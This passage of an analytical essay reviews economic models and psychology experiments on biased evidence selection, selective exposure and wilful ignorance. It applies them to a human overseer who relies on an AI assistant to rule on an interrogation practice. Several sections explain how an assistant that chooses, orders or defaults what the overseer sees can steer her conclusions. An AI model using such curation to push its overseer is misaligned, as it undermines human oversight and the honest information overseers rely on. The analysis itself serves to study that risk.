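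Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't commit to honest reporting gains no more than one who can, so the ceiling also applies to curators less scrupulous than the prosecutor, who must report everything. Tadepalli, an economist, applied the model to persuasive AI in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A cleverer assistant couldn't push a judge like this one past 60 per cent. But the ceiling holds only if the judge correctly allows for how the evidence reached her. She knows exactly how often the test flags innocent people, while an overseer rarely knows as much about how her assistant chooses what to show her.

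### Making the judge the designer

The judge could also design the investigation herself, without a prosecutor. Suppose she wants to convict, but her conscience will not let her convict anyone she thinks more likely innocent than guilty, and she reads the results correctly. The same arithmetic applies, so no investigation lets her convict more often than the prosecutor's test does, and she convicts 60 defendants in 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their model is closely connected to work in behavioural economics on people who care what they believe and choose their information accordingly.

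A judge who wants only to be right would choose the perfect investigation, convict 30 defendants in 100, and make no mistakes, while one who wants to acquit would run no test and convict nobody. In this model, when the judge chooses the investigation, the prosecutor can no longer steer her at all. But the result can still be anywhere from no convictions to 60 in 100, depending on what she wants.

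The effect of a bias can also depend on whether the person who gathers evidence or the person who decides has it. *Whose Bias?* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) models police who gather costly evidence to secure a conviction, and a decision-maker who convicts above a threshold. One of the two starts out overconfident that the defendant is guilty. An innocent defendant always prefers an unbiased decision-maker to a biased one, but may prefer police with some bias to police with none. This is probably because police who are sure of guilt expect a fair test to support conviction, so they have less to gain from a test that also incriminates the innocent. If one of the two must have a given amount of bias, the innocent defendant may even prefer that it be the decision-maker. Someone who chooses her own evidence fills both roles, so any overconfidence she has will affect both what she gathers and how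 she rules.

### Three articles that were certain to agree

The judge who wants to convict is unusual because she designs the test to favor conviction but interprets its result impartially. An ordinary reader may choose material that favors her side and then forget to allow for that bias.

Suppose the overseer is 70 per cent confident of H and searches for "interrogation success stories". She reads three articles, all supporting H, and counts each one as doubling the odds. Her odds rise from 7:3 to 56:3, which puts her confidence at about 95 per cent. But if her search was certain to return three supportive articles whether or not H is true, the likelihood ratio was 1 and she should still be at 70 per cent. Her mistake was to update on what the articles said without accounting for how she had searched for them.

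The error grows as readers move further apart. An overseer who starts at 30 per cent, looks for three articles against H, and counts each as halving the odds will fall to about 5 per cent. The other overseer started at 70 per cent and is now at about 95, so the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 90. If a broad selection would have contained equally strong articles on both sides and left both overseers where they began, the extra 50 points are entrenchment.

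Most searches aren't certain to succeed. Suppose hers had a 99 per cent chance of finding three such articles if H is true and a 90 per cent chance if H is false. The correct likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and her confidence should rise to 72 per cent. The articles may also provide evidence beyond the fact that they agree. She should become more confident if their case is stronger than she expected, and less confident if it is weaker.

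In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, the philosopher Bernhard Salow (2018) relies on this last point. He starts from Derek Parfit's suggestion that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow argues that this can't work for a reader who knows what she is doing and reasons well. Before she opens a creationist book, she expects it to list facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory, so her opinion should already take such facts into account. If the facts turn out less awkward than she expected, the book should strengthen her belief in evolution. Likewise, a juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she knew that the prosecution would present only incriminating facts.

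On this account, selecting evidence distorts belief only when people fail to correct for the selection. Salow thinks it plausible that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so Parfit's method might work well on actual readers.

An overseer can correct for a selection of evidence only if she knows how it was made. Choosing her own reading helps, because she knows which search terms she used, whereas she could only guess at a curator's motives. She still may not know how the search engine ranked the results.

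### Stopping when satisfied

An overseer could also pick her sources fairly but keep reading until she is as confident as she wants to be. If she updates correctly, this cannot guarantee the answer she wants, because her chance of ever rising from credence p to credence q is at most p/q.

The reasoning is the same as for the prosecutor's ceiling. If she stops as soon as her credence reaches q, or when the material runs out, her average final credence must equal her starting credence, p. If she reaches q with chance c, those cases contribute at least c × q to the average, and the rest can't contribute less than zero, so c × q is at most p. If she starts at 70 per cent, her chance of reaching 95 per cent is at most 74 per cent. If she starts at 30 per cent and needs only 50 per cent to rule as she wishes, her chance is at most 60 per cent, like the prosecutor's.

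If H is false, her chance of ever becoming 95 per cent confident of it is much smaller, at most about 12 per cent, however long she reads and however eager she is to stop. Among the cases in which she reaches 95 per cent, H is false in at most one in twenty, or at most 3.7 of every 100 cases overall. Since H is false in 30 of every 100 cases, she reaches 95 per cent in at most 3.7 of those 30.

Salow discusses a case that seems to break the rule by guaranteeing evidence that a coin is biased. You know that the coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and you decide to toss it until heads are ahead of tails, which is bound to happen eventually. But heads being ahead isn't always evidence of bias. If the biased coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time, a sequence of 50 heads and 49 tails is about six times more likely from the fair coin. A single head on the first toss would be evidence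 of bias, but only weak evidence.

The overseer in the reading-list example, who permitted or forbade the practice depending on which arguments she read first, broke this rule. She added up the points as she read them, without allowing for who had chosen their order. If she had known that the favourable arguments were deliberately put first, she should have treated them as weaker evidence of what the rest of the library contained.

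These limits apply to an overseer who is trying to raise her credence, but they don't prevent her from leaving it unchanged. If she is at 70 per cent and needs only 50 to permit the method, she can permit it without reading anything. Another overseer at 30 per cent can forbid it without reading anything. Neither has distorted her beliefs, and each one's expected posterior equals her prior because she has seen no new evidence. Yet their rulings depend entirely on their priors, whereas a conclusive broad reading would have led them to the same ruling. Correct updating is therefore compatible with extreme entrenchment. Good's theorem gives overseers a reason to read if they want to be right, but not if they mainly want a particular ruling.

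### Misreading what one finds

Every limit so far assumes that the overseer interprets each item correctly. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a person sometimes misinterprets new information as support for what she already believes, without realising it. She becomes overconfident, and the hypothesis she favours may be more likely wrong than right. She may even become almost certain of a false hypothesis with unlimited evidence.

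An invented case shows how this can happen. H is false, and each study the overseer reads has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, so it should multiply or divide her odds on H by 1.5. She favours H and misreads half of the studies against it as supporting it. Of ten studies, typically four support H and six oppose it, but she counts seven in favour and three against. Her odds rise about fivefold, and her confidence in H goes from 70 per cent to 92 per cent. Ten more such studies raise it to 98 per cent. Contrary to Good's theorem, more reading makes her worse off whenever she misreads more than one in six of the studies against H.

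This seems a fairly realistic account of a human overseer. It resembles the uneven scrutiny that Kelly described, except that Rabin and Schrag's readers make mistakes rather than finding real flaws. As with uneven scrutiny, assigning the overseer broader reading wouldn't help, because the studies in the example were already a fair sample.

### Evidence that doesn't reveal what it is

Salow's case against biased inquiry depends on a less obvious assumption, which he calls the access principle: you can always tell from your evidence what it includes and what it leaves out. Many philosophers deny this. They think that when you look at a red wall in good light, you have conclusive evidence that it is red, but that when trick lighting merely makes a wall look red, you lack such evidence and can't tell that you lack it.

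Salow shows that if you can't always tell what your evidence is, you could knowingly rig an inquiry in your favour. In his example, you want to believe that your colleagues like you, and a friend knows whether they do. You ask the friend to paint a white wall red if you are popular, and to shine a red light on it if you aren't. If you are popular, you see a red wall, which is conclusive evidence that you are. If you aren't, you learn nothing, because you can't tell that the wall only looks red. Starting from 50 per cent confidence that you are popular, you end at 100 per cent half the time and stay at 50 per cent the other half, an average of 75 per cent, with no risk of becoming less confident.

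A variant uses an unmarked clock that you can read only to within a minute. Your friend sets the hand to 53 if you are popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the hand is at 53, you can't rule anything out. If it is at 52, you can rule out 54, which removes one of the two ways of being unpopular, and your confidence that you are popular rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The same happens at 54. Looking at the clock therefore never lowers your confidence, and raises it only when you are unpopular.

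Salow thinks it absurd that either trick could work, and concludes that the access principle must be true. He also proves that, under some idealising assumptions, including perfect logic and no forgetting, deliberately biased inquiry is possible if and only if evidence can fail to reveal what it is. He acknowledges that some readers will accept that biased inquiry is possible and reject the principle.

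Nobody will set up a wall like this to decide about interrogation, but two of the assumptions are doubtful for a human reader. After three months in the library, an overseer probably can't list exactly what she has learned, and she will forget things. Salow sets aside cases of forgetting, such as asking a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular and then forgetting that you asked. An overseer can do something similar unintentionally if she remembers an article's argument but forgets the search term that led her to it. A written log of her searches would help her more than a better theory of evidence.

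### Ambiguous evidence and predictable drift

People can often predict which way their reading will move them. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no view on whether a certain distinction in the philosophy of language was sound, but most students at Oxford accepted it and most at Harvard didn't, so he could foresee how his choice would shape his opinion. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, uses this case to argue that people regularly violate the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. He accepts the link that Salow proved but draws the opposite conclusion, that predictable drift can be rational because evidence is often ambiguous, meaning that it can be rational to be unsure how to respond to it.

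His main example is a word puzzle. You see a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET, and have seven seconds to judge whether any English word fits. A fair coin decides whether the string has a solution. Suppose that in 100 trials, 50 strings have no solution, you find the word in 25, and you miss it in 25. When you find "planet", you know you should be certain. When you find nothing, the standard Bayesian answer is to lower your confidence that there is a word to one third, since 25 of the 75 unsuccessful searches had a solution. Your average confidence across all the trials then stays at 50 per cent.

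Dorst thinks this answer ignores the possibility that a solvable string looks faintly like a word, and that you may respond to the resemblance without being sure you have seen it. In his model, you should be two thirds confident that there is a word when you have missed one, and one third confident when there was none, though you can't be certain which case you are in. Your confidence is then never less accurate than the standard answer and sometimes more accurate. But its average is now 58 per cent, because evidence for a solution is easier to recognise than evidence against one, so your confidence rises further when there is a word than it falls when there isn't.

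He tested this by giving some participants a solvable string if the coin landed heads and others a solvable string if it landed tails. The first group's average confidence in heads was then 57.7 per cent, and the second group's was 36.3 per cent. Groups who saw marbles drawn from urns, where the right response was clear, diverged significantly less. The result fits the model by showing that this kind of search can make people's beliefs diverge, but it doesn't show that the divergence was rational. The urn results count against a general tendency to underreact to weak evidence, but people who gave too little weight to their own failed searches would produce the same pattern.

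Searching a study for flaws has the same structure as searching a string for a word. Finding a flaw gives you clear evidence, but finding none is ambiguous, because you may have missed one. An overseer who favours H and looks for flaws in the studies against it will, on average, drift towards H. Kelly thought such polarisation was reasonable only if people didn't notice their selective scrutiny, but Dorst argues that it can be reasonable even if they do. He simulated two groups of agents who started out 50 per cent confident in a claim, with each group better at spotting flaws in studies on a different side. Every agent always examined whichever of two studies it expected to make its beliefs more accurate, and the groups' beliefs diverged.

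In Dorst's model, a small average drift grows to near certainty only if the searches are repeated many times and the person forgets the details of each one while keeping the opinion it left her with. She can then foresee that she will become confident that most of the coins landed heads, even though each search on its own was a sensible way to learn about the coins. To allow this, Dorst has to weaken the usual standard of rationality, so that an update need only be expected to improve accuracy on the question the person cares about. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes his mechanism.

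For an overseer, whether she could avoid the drift matters more than whether we call it rational. Dorst concedes that someone choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she scrutinised both sides evenly. Yet each time she faces two conflicting studies, she expects to learn more by examining the one whose flaws she is better at finding. An overseer would therefore expect to be more accurate if she committed at the start to checking both sides equally than if she decided each day what to examine.

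## Laboratory studies of what people choose to read

In the models, an overseer who chose her own evidence might keep accurate beliefs or become nearly certain of a falsehood, depending partly on what she looked for. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what people look for. In the usual experiment, participants give a verdict in a mock trial, state an opinion on an issue such as abortion, or report a habit such as smoking. The researcher then offers them a list of articles on the same subject, whose titles or abstracts make clear which side each takes. Half support the participant's position and half oppose it. Participants mark the ones they want to read. Marking more agreeing than opposing articles is called a congeniality bias.

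The experiment began as a test of the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. He held that people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, so once they have committed to a decision, they look for information that supports it and neglect the rest. In an early test, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, and could then choose a speech for either position. Most chose the one they agreed with.

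However, when Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965, they found that laboratory experiments contradicted Festinger about as often as they supported him. They suggested instead that people see mostly agreeable information because their surroundings supply it, as Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) describe in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*. In *Selective Exposure to Information* (1967), Sears and Freedman applied this idea to the American election of 1940, in which Republicans had read mainly pro-Republican material. As Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) recount in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much as the Democrats, so there was more Republican material to read. After allowing for this, Sears and Freedman concluded that the Democrats had been the more selective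 readers.

A balanced library would solve the overseer's problem if people read one-sidedly only because of the material around them, but if they also prefer material they agree with, she could still choose one-sided reading from it.

### The average preference

Hart and colleagues combined 67 reports containing 91 studies, 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between people's preference for agreeing and for opposing material, measured in standard deviations. A second statistical model, which allows the true effect to vary between groups, gave 0.38. The conversion to odds is

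odds = e^(1.81 × *d*) = e^(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92

If people must choose between one agreeing and one opposing article, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean that about 66 in 100 choose the agreeing one. If they can choose as many as they like, 1.92 is the odds of choosing an agreeing article divided by the odds of choosing an opposing one. For example, people who choose 40 per cent of the opposing articles would choose about 56 per cent of the agreeing ones. This preference is clear, but most people who have it would still read a good deal from the other side.

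Preferences varied widely between groups. Strongly committed smokers in one 1965 experiment preferred supporting material (*d* = 3.32), while a group in another experiment from that year preferred opposing material (*d* = −1.50). Together, all the motives that Hart and colleagues coded explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Journals may have left out studies that found no preference, which would inflate the average. Hart and colleagues checked for this by plotting each group's effect against the group's size. They saw no gap where small studies with weak results would be missing if journals had rejected them. Seven groups from dissertations and theses had a much larger average effect (1.00) than the groups from journals (0.35), though eight groups from other unpublished documents had a slightly smaller one (0.28). These results are mildly reassuring, but 93 per cent of the groups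 came from journals, and inspecting a plot is a weaker safeguard than calculating a corrected average. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes how badly an uncorrected average can mislead. Early estimates put ego depletion, the supposed loss of willpower through use, at 0.6 standard deviations, but after correction and credible replications the effect appears to be below 0.1 and may not exist.

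### What strengthens or reverses it

Some studies compared groups that differed in a particular factor, which makes it less likely that other differences between studies explain the result. Hart and colleagues report these averages for them:

| Factor | *d* when high | *d* when low |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's view | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Commitment to one's view | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Connection with enduring values | 0.80 | 0.33 |
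| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Quality of the agreeing material | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Quality of the opposing material | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Usefulness of agreeing material compared with opposing material | 0.54 | −0.39 |
| Importance of the outcome to the participant | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Freedom to change the decision later | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The differences in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. Several of the other differences are based on few groups, with only six on each side for values and for closed-mindedness.

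Confidence and commitment often occur together, but they have opposite effects on whether people avoid opposing material. A confident person expects to be able to answer the other side, so she has less reason to avoid it. A committed person is attached to her view, perhaps because she chose it freely, worked hard on it, or expects to defend it to an audience, and this gives her more reason to avoid the other side. An overseer who has announced her leaning in public may therefore read more narrowly than one who has kept it to herself.

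People also show a stronger preference for agreement when an issue touches their values, and when they score high on questionnaires measuring dogmatism and similar traits. The importance of the outcome had no such effect. Across all 300 groups, people in the second model showed, if anything, a stronger preference for agreement when the result would affect them, but that difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues allowed for the connection with values.

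Researchers usually varied the quality of an article by changing its supposed author, for example from an economics professor to a 15-year-old. When the supposed author was a novice, participants had almost no preference for articles they agreed with. A weak opposing article poses little threat, and people choose more opposing material when it looks easy to refute. An assistant that finds the overseer the best arguments on both sides might therefore strengthen her preference for arguments on her own side.

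Only usefulness reversed the preference. People who expected to write an essay defending their view chose agreeing material, while those preparing for a debate wanted to know what their opponents would say. Where opposing material was more useful, the average was −0.39, which means odds of about two to one in its favour. That average comes from only 11 groups, but the change is large. It suggests requiring an overseer to write a reply to the best case against her ruling, which would give her a reason to read that case.

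Receiving support for their view just before choosing also seemed to weaken participants' preference. Across all the groups, the preference was 0.16 after support and 0.38 after neither support nor a challenge. A challenge did not increase it, however, and the studies that directly varied whether participants received support or a challenge showed no reliable difference.

An overseer who rules on harsh interrogation resembles the groups that more strongly preferred agreeing material. Her question touches her values, and the average *d* across all the groups was 0.51 for such issues and 0.24 for others. She is setting a general rule, and the average was 0.50 for general issues and 0.23 for specific ones, such as whether to renew a manager's contract. She may read in private, and the average was 0.45 for people whose views were anonymous and 0.32 for people whose views were not. These features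 overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. A *d* of about 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for her. That gives odds of about 2.5 to 1, so she would take the agreeing article in roughly 71 of 100 either-or choices. However, most participants were students deciding within a single session, and none had three months or the power to direct an AI.

### One article at a time

The overseer will also come across articles one at a time, deciding whether to read each before she sees the next, rather than choosing from a list of her whole library. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Thelen (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, tested whether this makes a difference. They asked 36 students in Munich for a preliminary decision on whether health insurance should cover alternative medicine. They then offered 16 one-page expert statements, eight on each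 side, with a two-sentence summary of each. Half the students saw all the summaries together. The others saw them in pairs, one from each side, and read the statements they had chosen before seeing the next pair.

Students who saw the full list chose an average of 3.2 agreeing statements and 2.4 opposing ones. Those who saw the statements in sequence chose 5.3 and 2.9. Their surplus of agreeing statements was about three times as large (2.3 compared with 0.8) because they chose more agreeing statements, not because they avoided opposing ones. The agreeing share of their reading was therefore only modestly higher, at 64 per cent compared with 57.

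A second experiment, with 60 students, tested two features of reading in sequence separately. Some students saw the titles one by one and others saw a full list. In each group, some read each article as soon as they chose it and others waited until the end. Only the way they saw the titles reliably affected how one-sided their choices were, so the students probably didn't become more one-sided by being persuaded by the agreeing articles along the way. Jonas and colleagues think that each new title made the students compare it with their decision, and that repeatedly recalling the decision made them more committed to it.

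To test this explanation, they had some students rate each article's likely credibility, persuasiveness and author before choosing. Among students who saw the titles in sequence, the surplus of agreeing articles fell from 3.1 to 1.1, about the same as with a full list. But the exercise mainly made these students read less. They chose 2.6 agreeing articles instead of 5.1, and 1.5 opposing ones instead of 2.1.

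The ratings also suggest how a one-sided selection can seem reasonable to the person making it. On a ten-point scale, students gave agreeing articles an average of 6.3 for persuasiveness and opposing ones 3.1, although an earlier test had found the two sides' arguments comparably strong. Fischer, Jonas and colleagues (2005) found that people prefer agreeing material more strongly when they may choose only a few items, and gave a similar explanation. Under such a limit, people try to pick the best information, but their judgement of what is best already favours their own side. An overseer could sincerely choose the article that looks better every time and still end up with a one-sided selection.

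Showing people a record of their choices may not make their later choices more balanced. In another experiment, 17 students chose from eight titles one at a time, saw a sheet with their choices marked, and then chose from a list of eight more. Their surplus of agreeing articles was 0.9 in the first round and 1.1 in the second. A log of her searches might help an overseer discount what she has read, but these students didn't use theirs to correct the balance. Asking people to justify their choice of articles seems more promising. In earlier experiments by Jonas and Frey, this requirement weakened or even reversed the preference for agreeing articles. Expecting to defend a verdict tends to strengthen that preference, so it matters whether an overseer has to justify her choice of reading or her verdict.

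In the four Munich experiments, 157 of the 173 students favoured covering alternative medicine, so "agreeing" articles were nearly always favourable to alternative medicine. This is a serious weakness, because students may simply have found those articles more interesting. In two of the experiments, the few students who took the other side chose more opposing than agreeing articles, which fits this explanation. Jonas and colleagues suggest instead that voting against something makes people feel obliged to hear both sides.

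An experiment in Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001), *Konfirmatorische Informationssuche bei simultaner vs. sequentieller Informationsvorgabe*, again found a stronger preference when people saw items in sequence. It is less clear how the preference changes over a longer search. Jonas and colleagues saw no trend from the first choices to the last, whereas Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), in *The process of selective exposure*, found that the preference weakens as a search goes on. Whether it weakens could matter a great deal over three months, but both teams studied much shorter searches.

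### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In most of these experiments, choosing the agreeable article cost nothing, but Frimer and colleagues offered a smaller prize to people who chose it. In September 2015 they asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal throughout the country, assigned them eight statements against their own view, and entered them in a draw for $10. Participants could switch to eight statements on their own side, but their prize would then be $7. Sixty-three per cent switched, including 64 per cent of supporters of same-sex marriage and 61 per cent of opponents. In a second sample of 245 people, 62 per cent switched.

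People gave up less money than this may suggest. They gave up the $3 only if they won, and the researchers did not tell them the odds. If one person in 202 had won, the expected cost of switching would have been about one and a half cents. The study also had no comparison group that could choose neutral reading, so its results can't separate dislike of the other side from attraction to one's own.

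Another of their studies offers a better comparison because it included undecided voters as a baseline. Before the 2015 Canadian election, the researchers asked voters how interested they were in hearing why other people supported each party. Supporters of both the left-wing New Democrats and the Conservatives were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side, but only New Democrat supporters were less interested than undecided voters in hearing from the other side. As with the Munich students, the wish for more agreement showed up more consistently than the wish to avoid disagreement.

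Participants in a later study expected that listening to the other side on same-sex marriage would make them angry, take effort, or harm their relationship with the speaker. An overseer who reads alone has no relationship with the speaker. But people also preferred to hear from their own side about aisle and window seats, and about Coke and Pepsi, so the preference doesn't require a moral conflict. These experiments don't test whether people also avoid facts that would oblige them to make a sacrifice.

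### Later evidence on the 2009 estimate

Frimer and colleagues combined their own studies and found an effect of about 0.6 for both liberals and conservatives. This is larger than the 0.46 that Hart and colleagues found for political issues, but most of the newer studies measured stated interest rather than what people chose to read.

Direct replications of earlier experiments have had mixed results. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *Selective exposure and information quantity*, found that people offered ten items preferred those that agreed with their decision, and proposed that the number of items explains why other studies find the opposite. The replication atlas kept by the open-science group FORRT lists one successful replication of this work, in 2015, and one failed replication, in 2023.

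Two claims about what strengthens the preference held up less well. According to FORRT's *Self-regulation and selective exposure*, a 2015 replication failed to confirm that people with depleted self-control search differently. FORRT's *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information* lists a 2024 study by Klebba and Winter in which threats did not make people with authoritarian attitudes choose more agreeable material. The average preference doesn't depend on either claim, but these failures are a reason for caution about factors supported by evidence from only a few groups.

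*Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported that effects in replications of 100 psychology studies averaged half their original size. If the 2009 average shrank by as much, *d* would be 0.18, and about 58 people in 100 would choose the agreeing article instead of 66. The actual shrinkage is probably smaller, because an average over 300 groups is less vulnerable to lucky results than a single study.

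The preference may also depend on having made a decision. In three consumer studies, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, found no bias in what people looked for before they chose a product. Both before and after choosing, however, people evaluated information in favour of the product they preferred. If this carries over to moral questions, an overseer with only a leaning might search fairly evenly until someone asks her for a preliminary ruling. Researchers who record her prior verdict to measure entrenchment might then increase the bias they want to study.

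Format may matter too. Wimmer and colleagues (2026) compared stories with explanatory texts and suggest that people may be more willing to consider a challenge to their beliefs when it appears in an explanatory text than when it appears in a story.

The later evidence supports the existence of the preference but does not settle its size. For a student choosing from a labelled list, 0.36 remains a reasonable estimate. For an overseer, the estimate is less certain than its narrow margin of error, 0.34 to 0.39, suggests.

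### Choosing an article and being moved by it

In many of these experiments, participants never receive the articles they ask for. The researcher counts the choices and ends the session. The count alone is weak evidence of what participants would have concluded after reading.

How much selective reading entrenches a view depends on how much each article moves the reader and whether she corrects for how she chose the articles. Suppose the overseer is 70 per cent confident that the interrogation method has prevented attacks, and reads 20 articles in the proportion that the 2009 average implies, 13 for her view and 7 against. If each article multiplies or divides her odds by 1.1, she ends at about 80 per cent. If each one doubles or halves them, she ends above 99 per cent. If she corrects fully for her selection, as Salow's ideal reader would, the six extra supporting articles don't change her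 confidence.

The usual experiment also can't show whether choosing what to read protects an overseer from being steered. Its participants choose from a carefully prepared list, for which the researcher has already found the articles, labelled them by side and made the numbers equal. An overseer in an ordinary library may not know which side an article supports until she has read it, and may find many more articles on one side than on the other.

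People can read opposing material in order to argue against it, so choosing it doesn't prove they have an open mind either. In *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, Buder and colleagues (2023) report three experiments with 320 participants in a discussion forum. The more participants disagreed with a comment, the more likely they were to reply to it. This tendency was stronger when the forum was friendly to the participant's own view, and in that setting it was associated with more extreme attitudes.

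## Experiments on avoiding morally inconvenient information

In most studies of selective exposure, participants lose only a few minutes by reading the other side's article. The overseer may have more to lose. If the doctor's report on the interrogation method is as bad as she suspects, she will have to forbid a practice she would rather permit, and perhaps admit that she was wrong to allow it before. Economists have studied a simple version of her position by letting people find out, for free, whether the choice that pays them more hurts somebody else, and recording who looks.

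### A dollar and a button

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) adapted the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both players get, in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. The first player always gets $6 for choosing option A and $5 for choosing option B, but the other player's payment also depends on which of two payoff tables applies.

| Option | Interests conflict: chooser / other | Interests agree: chooser / other |
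|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 per cent of choosers who knew their interests conflicted with a stranger's chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four dollars more. Other choosers knew only that the two tables were equally likely, and could click a button to see which one applied. Forty-four per cent didn't look, and 86 per cent of those took A. Among the people who looked and found a conflict, only 25 per cent took A, about the same as in the first group.

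Once a chooser has decided not to look, taking A isn't unkind, because either option gives the other person $3 on average and B pays the chooser a dollar less. The decision that matters is whether to look. If she looks and then does whatever helps the other person, that person always gets $5 and she averages $5.50. If she takes A without looking, she gets $6, which is 50 cents more, but the other person averages $3, which is $2 less.

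Anyone who cared only about how the money ended up, and cared enough to choose B in the open version, would therefore have clicked. About 74 per cent of people should have done so, but only 56 per cent did. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, where even the researchers couldn't link choices to individuals. This makes self-image a more likely explanation than reputation.

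Spiekermann mentions a more charitable explanation, that some people think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know it will help. But a person who holds that view has a reason not to find out whether it will help. Spiekermann also argues that people have obligations of inquiry. If they can easily learn something that would let them act better, they ought to learn it, so not knowing is no excuse when they could have found out by clicking a button.

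### How many people don't look

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. Two of the researchers, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, write in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that altruistic choices fell from 55 per cent when people were given the facts to 39 per cent when they could avoid them, a drop of more than a quarter.

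Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 of the same studies and found rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 per cent, with a median of 44. People avoid the facts more often under time pressure and less often when generosity costs little. Some stay ignorant even when it costs them money. Labelling the selfish choice as corrupt and appealing to empathy made no difference in the studies that tried them, and Norwegian researchers didn't find the usual effect. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, complain that nobody had specified the idea as a theory, so studies that claim to test it interpret its core concepts differently.

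The way a choice is presented can greatly affect how often people avoid information. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when people had to ask to see the payoffs, less common when they had to choose whether to see them, and least common when they saw them unless they declined. Similarly, one AI assistant might open the doctor's report on the overseer's screen, while another lists it with a link. She has access to the same documents and can refuse to read the report in both cases, but if she resembles these participants, she is more likely to read it in the first. An assistant that sets the default therefore keeps some influence over what the overseer reads, even when she formally chooses all of it.

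### An excuse, or just inattention?

People might leave the payoffs hidden because they want an excuse, because they are lazy or distracted, or because they would take A whatever they learned. Vu and Leib tried to separate these motives by comparing people who chose to look with people who received the facts without asking. Those who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to choose generously. If inattention were the only reason for not looking, the two groups would have been equally generous. Vu and Leib infer that people who look tend to want to help, and that people who don't look are at least partly protecting themselves from their own judgement.

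Indifference could easily have produced a gap between the groups, although they think that it, too, would have left none. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 55 would be generous if they knew the facts and 45 would not. Eighteen of the 55 overlook the button or can't be bothered to click it, and take A. Twenty-two of the 45 don't click because the answer wouldn't change what they do. So 40 stay ignorant. Of the 60 who look, 37 are generous, which is 62 per cent, seven points above 55. Generosity in the whole group drops from 55 per cent to 37. These numbers nearly match the published ones, even though nobody in the example wanted an excuse.

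Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a better test by keeping the game the same but sending the chooser's own payment to a third person. The chooser could now look at the payoffs and pick the fair option without losing money, so protecting her image gave her no reason to avoid looking. Any avoidance that remained must have had another cause. Across studies with 4,626 participants in total, the wish to protect one's image explained at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance in the original game. If 40 people in 100 don't look, that is at most 8 to 14 people. The others may have been lazy, inattentive or confused, or they may have disliked weighing one person's interests against another's.

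So some people do stay ignorant to have an excuse, but this explains the smaller part of the ignorance. The cause matters to anyone who designs an overseer's reading, because putting the doctor's report on her screen will get her to read it if she had merely overlooked it, but if she wants an excuse she may find another one. *Partial ignorance* (2025), a review article, proposes that people who can't avoid an inconvenient fact limit their exposure to it, look for information that contradicts it, or interpret it to suit themselves. An overseer who must read the report could skim it and then spend a week reading criticism of it.

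### Reading until the news improves

An overseer with three months can also keep reading until she likes the answer. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published a study of this habit in 1992. In one experiment, participants used a paper strip, which never changed colour, to test their saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Some believed this result meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the unwelcome result took longer to accept it and were more likely to check it again.

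Checking a worrying test result is sensible, but someone who checks only the worrying ones will correct false alarms and miss false reassurance. Ditto and Lopez thought people are more sceptical of information they don't want, so their participants may have judged the evidence differently as well as stopped gathering it at a different point.

In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) isolated the decision to stop gathering information. Their 496 participants in Bonn, most of them students, each chose between two options, x and y. One option would take €4 from another participant, but the chooser didn't know which. About half the choosers were paid a €1.25 bonus if they chose x, and the rest had nothing to gain from either option.

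Before choosing, participants could draw balls from a computerised box, free of charge and for as long as they liked. The box held 100 balls, of which 60 were white if x was harmless and 40 were white if x was harmful. The probability that x was harmless started at 35 per cent, and the screen showed the correct updated probability after every draw. Participants therefore did not need to interpret the evidence and could hardly misread it.

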